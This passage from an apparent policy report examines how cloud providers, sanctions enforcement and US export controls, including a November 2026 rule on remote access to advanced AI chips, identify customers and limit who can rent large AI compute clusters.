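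Theft of weights falls somewhere between the two. Copyright holders send so many complaints because they search for copies and benefit from removing them. A developer would have the same incentive if somebody posted its stolen weights on a public site, but searching would not turn up weights that the thief kept on a private server.

The hash matching that yields so many detections on Amazon Photos would not identify altered models, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. Even to identify unaltered models, an infrastructure provider would have to read the customer's disk.

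Large AI workloads differ from websites most in how hard they are to move to another provider. A spammer can rent a cheap server from thousands of companies, but training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips linked by a fast network, and few companies have a spare cluster that size. A customer who was cut off could easily move the model's weights, but they would be of little use for further training until the customer found another cluster.

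A bulletproof host for frontier training would be expensive to set up. If AI chips cost $30,000 each, 10,000 of them would cost $300 million before the building and electricity. Aeza could keep operating by changing its network number because its machines could stay where they were. A host with 10,000 chips could do the same, but it would still depend on a few manufacturers for replacements and would struggle to hide its site.

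A customer who needs only eight chips can use a reseller, as criminals did with MaxiDed. Identity checks would probably hinder such a customer less than they hinder a spammer, because the customer needs only one account that lasts ten hours, while a spammer may need new accounts every week.

The usual practice of warning the customer first could even make matters worse if the customer has deliberately made a dangerous model, because a day's notice gives them plenty of time to copy it. Warnings work for AWS because most customers who receive one want to fix the problem, and they would also suit a firm with a stolen API key.

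## What sanctions and export-control enforcement shows about identity checks

A host that waits for complaints may learn who its customer is only after the harm has happened. Sanctions and export controls make companies ask who a customer is before they sell. US sanctions are especially strict because the government can fine a company even if it didn't know its customer was on a sanctions list. Amazon and Microsoft have both paid such fines.

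### Fines for poor screening

In July 2020 Amazon agreed to pay $134,523 to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions. Between 2011 and 2018, Amazon had accepted orders from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, from staff at sanctioned countries' embassies, and from people on the sanctions list. According to OFAC's notice, Amazon's software didn't flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea", because it recognised neither the city nor the spelling. It also missed some listed people who had given their names correctly.

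Most of the orders were for cheap retail goods and services, so the case is better evidence about Amazon's address checks than about AWS. Amazon reviewed its screening, improved the software and trained its staff.

Microsoft's case, settled in April 2023, is more relevant to the cloud because it involved software licences and online services. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations from 2012 to 2019, worth about $12.1 million. Most involved sanctioned Russian companies or customers in Crimea. Microsoft paid OFAC about $2.98 million, and a related settlement with BIS, the export-control agency, brought the total to about $3.3 million.

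Much of the trouble arose because Microsoft sold through resellers in Russia and didn't always find out who the final customer was. Even when it had the information, its screening missed names in Cyrillic or Chinese characters and failed to combine addresses and tax numbers from its own databases. It also missed companies owned by people on the sanctions list. US sanctions generally cover any company in which listed people own at least half, even if the company itself isn't listed.

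Some of Microsoft's Russian employees also bypassed the checks. After the company rejected a subsidiary of a sanctioned construction group, they arranged the subsidiary's orders under another name. Microsoft later closed sanctioned customers' accounts, combined its screening data, and began researching ownership in customers' own languages. It dismissed or disciplined the employees involved.

Both companies reported their own violations, and OFAC judged neither case egregious, so the fines were far below the legal maximums of more than $1 billion for Amazon and $400 million for Microsoft. Amazon paid about half the value of the orders and Microsoft about a quarter. Those sums are trivial for either company, so the possible maximum is a better reason to check customers carefully, especially for a smaller cloud company that couldn't survive a fine that large.

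### The proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

Sanctions law bars companies from serving certain customers but doesn't prescribe how to identify an ordinary customer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes a more specific system for AI. Cloud companies would verify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government.

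Egan and Heim saw two advantages in controlling cloud access rather than chip sales. A cloud company can limit how much computing a customer gets and can cut the customer off later, while a government can do neither once it has let somebody buy 10,000 chips.

In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a much broader rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. It would have required US infrastructure providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little they spent. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and identified the account's real owners. They would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. A provider with an approved programme for deterring abuse could have sought an exemption.

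The second part of the proposal would have required providers to report foreign customers' training runs for large models that people might use in cyberattacks. Providers would have had 15 days to report a run after it took place or after they learned of it.

One objection was about privacy. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone, so a rule about foreigners would lead to identity checks on Americans too. The resulting files would be valuable to thieves. Egan and Heim's version largely avoids these problems because it applies only to a small number of very large customers, most of them companies.

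Thorough checks also cost less relative to revenue when the customer is large. If a check costs $20, it uses up four months' revenue from a customer who pays $5 a month for a small web server. A customer who rents 1,000 AI chips at $3 an hour each pays $72,000 a day, so the provider could spend thousands of dollars investigating that customer and use only a small share of one day's revenue.

Cloud companies also feared losing customers to foreign competitors that asked fewer questions. This worry was reasonable for small servers, which thousands of companies rent out, but less so for huge AI clusters, because few existed abroad. It becomes more reasonable as other countries build them. Egan and Heim proposed persuading other governments to adopt similar rules.

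The government appears not to have finalized the 2024 rule. The rule's reporting duty was based on the executive order that the government revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an older order from January 2021, so the revocation didn't remove their legal basis.

### Renting chips that a customer couldn't buy

Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for years a Chinese company could still rent the same chips abroad.

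*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion. In that opinion, BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, a view it confirmed in 2014. The rules covered sending hardware, software or controlled technical information abroad, but a customer who rents a machine receives the results of a computation without the machine being moved.

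Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully bought 10,000 AI chips. A developer in Beijing could rent them, upload its training data and download the finished model. The chips would stay in Malaysia, and the company wouldn't need an export licence for the rental.

The Beijing developer would have found it harder to buy the chips for its own Malaysian data centre. Since November 2023, a US licence requirement has covered chips for any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chips go to another country, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026). The developer therefore had a legal reason to rent from another company. Chinese companies found many of their partners in Southeast Asia, according to Wright's *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (2026).

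In August 2024 Reuters showed how easily a customer could do this. It reviewed more than 50 procurement documents that Chinese institutions had posted on public databases. One from March 2024 showed that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. US rules barred the sale of both chips to China. The university bought the account through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology.

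Reuters found at least 11 Chinese institutions seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named AWS as the provider, though they used intermediaries. AWS said it followed the applicable US laws, which could well be true because renting out cloud computing wasn't an export.

Shenzhen University spent $28,000, a tiny amount by AI standards. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, that buys 7,000 chip-hours, enough to run eight chips for about 36 days. AWS would have had no reason to notice a bill of that size, and the name on the account may have been the intermediary's. The purchase came to light because the university published an invitation to tender, which a company trying to hide would not do.

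### Customer checks as a condition of buying chips

BIS began using chip licences to impose identity checks before it closed the rental gap. In January 2026 it agreed to consider applications to sell certain chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of normally refusing them. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register (2026), include "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount sold to customers in the United States.

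The company that receives the chips must check who uses them, so a Chinese cloud company that buys them must screen its own customers on behalf of the US government. Pillsbury, a law firm, explains that an independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export, but nobody can test a customer list in the same way. If the buyer lets a barred military institute use the chips, BIS may never find out, and if it did, its main response would be to refuse the next shipment.

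Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) found that the US government had applied many identity and security requirements through individual licences and agreements with other countries. This lets the government tailor requirements to each buyer, but it leaves other data-centre companies unsure what is expected of them.

A clarification from BIS on 31 May 2026 left similar uncertainty. BIS confirmed that the headquarters requirement was still in force, but said that "bona fide operators" of data centres didn't yet have to stop using chips they already had. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS hadn't defined "bona fide operators".

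### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security finally addressed chip rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The main provision, 15 CFR 744.24, still controls the movement of chips, but its application now also depends on who will use them over a network.

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), of which China is the most important. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

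In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely. BIS can infer knowledge when a company ignores obvious signs or deliberately avoids finding out, so a data centre can't protect itself by never asking where a customer comes from. A data centre that investigates properly but is deceived by a good forgery has a defence that it would lack under sanctions law.

When a company is liable even for honest mistakes, it may refuse every customer who looks risky, including many lawful ones. The knowledge standard is fairer to those customers, but it lets a company settle for complete paperwork when it should investigate further.

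BIS expects data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership and control. The licence requirement also covers indirect access, so it still applies when the Chinese customer buys through a reseller.

#### How many chips

The rule applies when the access exceeds 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", or TPP. US export rules calculate a chip's TPP from its peak speed and the length of the numbers it works with:

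TPP = 2 × peak multiply-and-add steps a second, in trillions × bits per number

The 2 is there because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

2 × 495 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The limit in H100s is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough. The limit is much lower than the 100,000-chip clusters in California's vetoed bill, but far above the eight chips that run the laboratory firm's chatbot, whose combined TPP is about 1% of the limit.

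The unit measures capacity, so a customer who rents 750 H100s stays below the limit whether it keeps them for a day or ten years. Running at 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 10^25 operations in just over a year, the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A patient developer could therefore train a fairly large model without exceeding the American limit. Reaching 10^26 operations would take more than ten years, so the limit does much more to slow frontier training than to prevent smaller projects.

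A Malaysian provider renting 500 H100s to a company with a Chinese parent would not need a licence under this provision, because the chips' combined TPP is 7.9 million. If the customer asked for 300 more, the total would rise to about 12.6 million and the provider would have to get a licence first.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this applies even to chips that reached the data centre lawfully for another purpose. It also applies to American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

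The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance work between them and copy data to one another. A provider therefore can't avoid the limit by placing 400 chips in each of two buildings and running them as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. That could be a sensible way to comply, but it could also help a provider stay under the limit, especially if the customer only wants to serve a model, because each copy of the model can answer questions on its own.

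#### What happens to existing customers

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence to continue. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of research by the chip-industry firm SemiAnalysis, gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. A customer that already had 10,000 chips could almost complete a 90-day training run before then.

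A data centre that keeps operating without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This threat should work well on a company that needs new chips every year, but less well on one that has all the chips it wants or gets them from smugglers.

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion is unusually high. American companies are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

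Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. Nvidia reportedly told partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The rule has evidently frightened suppliers, but it is too early to know how much computing Chinese developers have lost.

The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. A Chinese social-media company could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model. The provider would know who the customer was and how many chips it had, but to tell whether the exemption applied, it would also need to know what the chips were doing. Telemetry may not reveal the difference, because recommender systems need training too.

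#### Why Congress may go further

The November rule only narrows the 2009 position. A licence is still needed only when someone exports or re-exports chips, or changes their use abroad. The new provision therefore doesn't seem to cover a data centre in the United States whose chips never leave the country, even if its customer is in Beijing.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control remote access itself, wherever the chips are. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that the bill had passed the House of Representatives by November, and they expected it or a similar bill to advance. In early December, however, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it among legislation to come.

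With that power, BIS could regulate an AWS account even if no chip had been exported. It would still have to decide how much computing power should trigger regulation, since a limit of 760 chips, for example, would not have covered Shenzhen University's purchase.

### The control on model weights that never took effect

The government also briefly planned to control exports of the most powerful models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created an export-control category for the weights of advanced closed models.

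The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it excluded open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open ones. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could have exported weights to most destinations without a licence, but BIS wanted strict security wherever a company stored the most advanced American models abroad.

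That would have given the government direct influence over where a developer stored its weights and how a foreign data centre protected them. It would not have stopped thieves, since they don't apply for licences. Its main security benefit would have been making every lawful copy harder to steal.

The US government announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights. The United States therefore controls advanced chips much more closely than the models people train on them. The reason is partly practical, since 10,000 chips are much harder to move unnoticed than a file of weights.

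The same 2025 rule contained an exception for small chip purchases of up to 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The new rental limit is less than half of that.

### Who gets through

The table shows how identity and quantity checks would work on five customers, assuming that none has a licence or an exemption.

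| Customer | What the provider's identity check finds | Does the November rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer openly renting 2,000 H100s in Malaysia | Its real headquarters | Yes |
| The same developer using a Singapore shell company | A Singapore company, unless the provider traces the owner | Only if the provider discovers or should suspect the truth |
| A Chinese university renting eight chips through a reseller | The reseller | No, if the total stays below the limit |
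| An American removing a model's refusals on eight rented chips | A genuine name and payment card | No |
| A thief using an American company's login | The victim | No |

The first row matters because many large companies will obey a clear rule. They usually want contracts, support and a good reputation. Before November 2026, a Chinese developer could rent 2,000 chips abroad without hiding anything. Now it has to get a licence, rent less or deceive somebody. Deception at that scale takes money and planning, and creates evidence that a bank, employee or journalist may find.

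The obvious way to deceive a provider is to use a shell company. A developer could pay a local director to open a company in Singapore and list other people as its owners. The company would have real registration papers and a real address, so the provider would need to check more than documents. It would also have to ask where the money came from and whether the business made sense. Someone should also visit the office if, for example, a two-month-old company with one employee wants to spend $144,000 a day on 2,000 chips.

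Even careful identity checks can fail when the seller wants the sale. Some Microsoft employees disguised a customer that the company had already rejected. A data centre operator with thousands of idle servers and a large loan to repay has a similar incentive to accept a customer's doubtful explanation.

Smuggling shows how much can get past checks on buyers. Patel and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's model of the supply chain, and smuggling is hard to measure. But even if the estimate were five times too high, it would still mean a major failure to find out where the chips were going. According to Stan, US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was one of the smuggling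 routes.

A provider that runs smuggled chips in China won't check its customers for the US government. Identity rules for cloud companies therefore depend on controls over the chips. Tighter rental rules may also make smuggling more profitable.

The November rule covers indirect access through resellers, but a data centre can apply it only if the reseller reveals its customers. The reseller may refuse, because the data centre could use the list to approach those customers itself. An outside auditor could check the list instead, or the reseller could report its customers' combined total processing performance (TPP) by country of headquarters. The second option would let the data centre count the chips without learning the customers' names, though it would have to trust the reseller's research on them. The 2024 proposal went further by requiring foreign resellers to run their own identity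 checks.

A determined customer could also split its computing among several companies so that each stays below the limit. As with the proposed compute audits, the quantity check then works only if someone links the companies to the same owner.

Small jobs escape for the simpler reason that they need far fewer chips than the limit. A customer with 750 chips, still below the limit, could match the computing of the ten-hour, eight-chip fine-tuning job in about six and a half minutes. BIS could lower the limit to eight chips, but then it would be licensing university projects and customer-service chatbots. Export control works by examining a manageable number of large transactions, and there are far too many small ones to examine.

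The November rule is also meant to limit what companies from particular countries can do with American chips, rather than to catch harmful use by lawful customers. An American criminal can give a real name, pay with a valid card and rent eight chips for an afternoon. A virologist with bad intentions at the laboratory firm would pass an even stricter check, because they do work at a laboratory.

A verified name is still useful after an attack, because the provider can tell the police who was paying for the server. A customer who has shown a passport has more reason to fear being identified than one who signed up with a temporary email address, unless the passport was stolen.
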